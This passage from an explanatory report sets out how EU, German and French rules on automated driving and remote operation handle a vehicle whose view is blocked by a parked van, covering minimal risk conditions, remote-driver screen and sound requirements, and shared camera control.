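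### Rules that touch on blocked views

The EU regulation's requirement for "risk minimising behaviour" around obstructed pedestrians applies to the ADS and does not mention remote approval. The regulation also allows a vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. If a company counted the wait behind the van as a minimal risk condition, an operator could not properly let the car proceed while the van was still there. Treating the wait as an ordinary stop avoids this problem.

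The regulation also allows a person to drive the vehicle by remote control from up to 10 m away after a minimal risk maneuver. A field worker on the sidewalk could stand where the lane hidden by the van is visible, whereas an operator at a distant desk would need another camera to see it.

Germany requires a remote driver's screens to show at least 210 degrees of the view ahead for cars and light vans, and allows only parts such as roof pillars and wipers to interrupt it. This rule covers obstructions on the vehicle itself, not a van beside it. The workstation must also reproduce outside sounds so that the driver can tell their direction, which might let the driver hear a car before it appears. The driver cannot turn these sounds off. An application for an operating area must include danger spots, so an authority could exclude a corner where a building always blocks the view, but it cannot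 map parked vans in advance.

The French guidance discusses letting an operator turn or zoom a camera to see more. If the ADS uses the same camera, this changes what the ADS perceives and could introduce an error. One solution the guidance suggests is to allow this only while the vehicle is stopped and the ADS is inactive, and to restart the ADS once it controls the camera again. With separate cameras, the operator could look around at any time, even during a maneuver. At the van corner, an operator sharing a camera under this restriction could move it while the car is stopped behind the line, but not while the car edges forward, when the operator most needs to look left. The guidance notes that manufacturers did not consider such camera functions operationally available in 2024.
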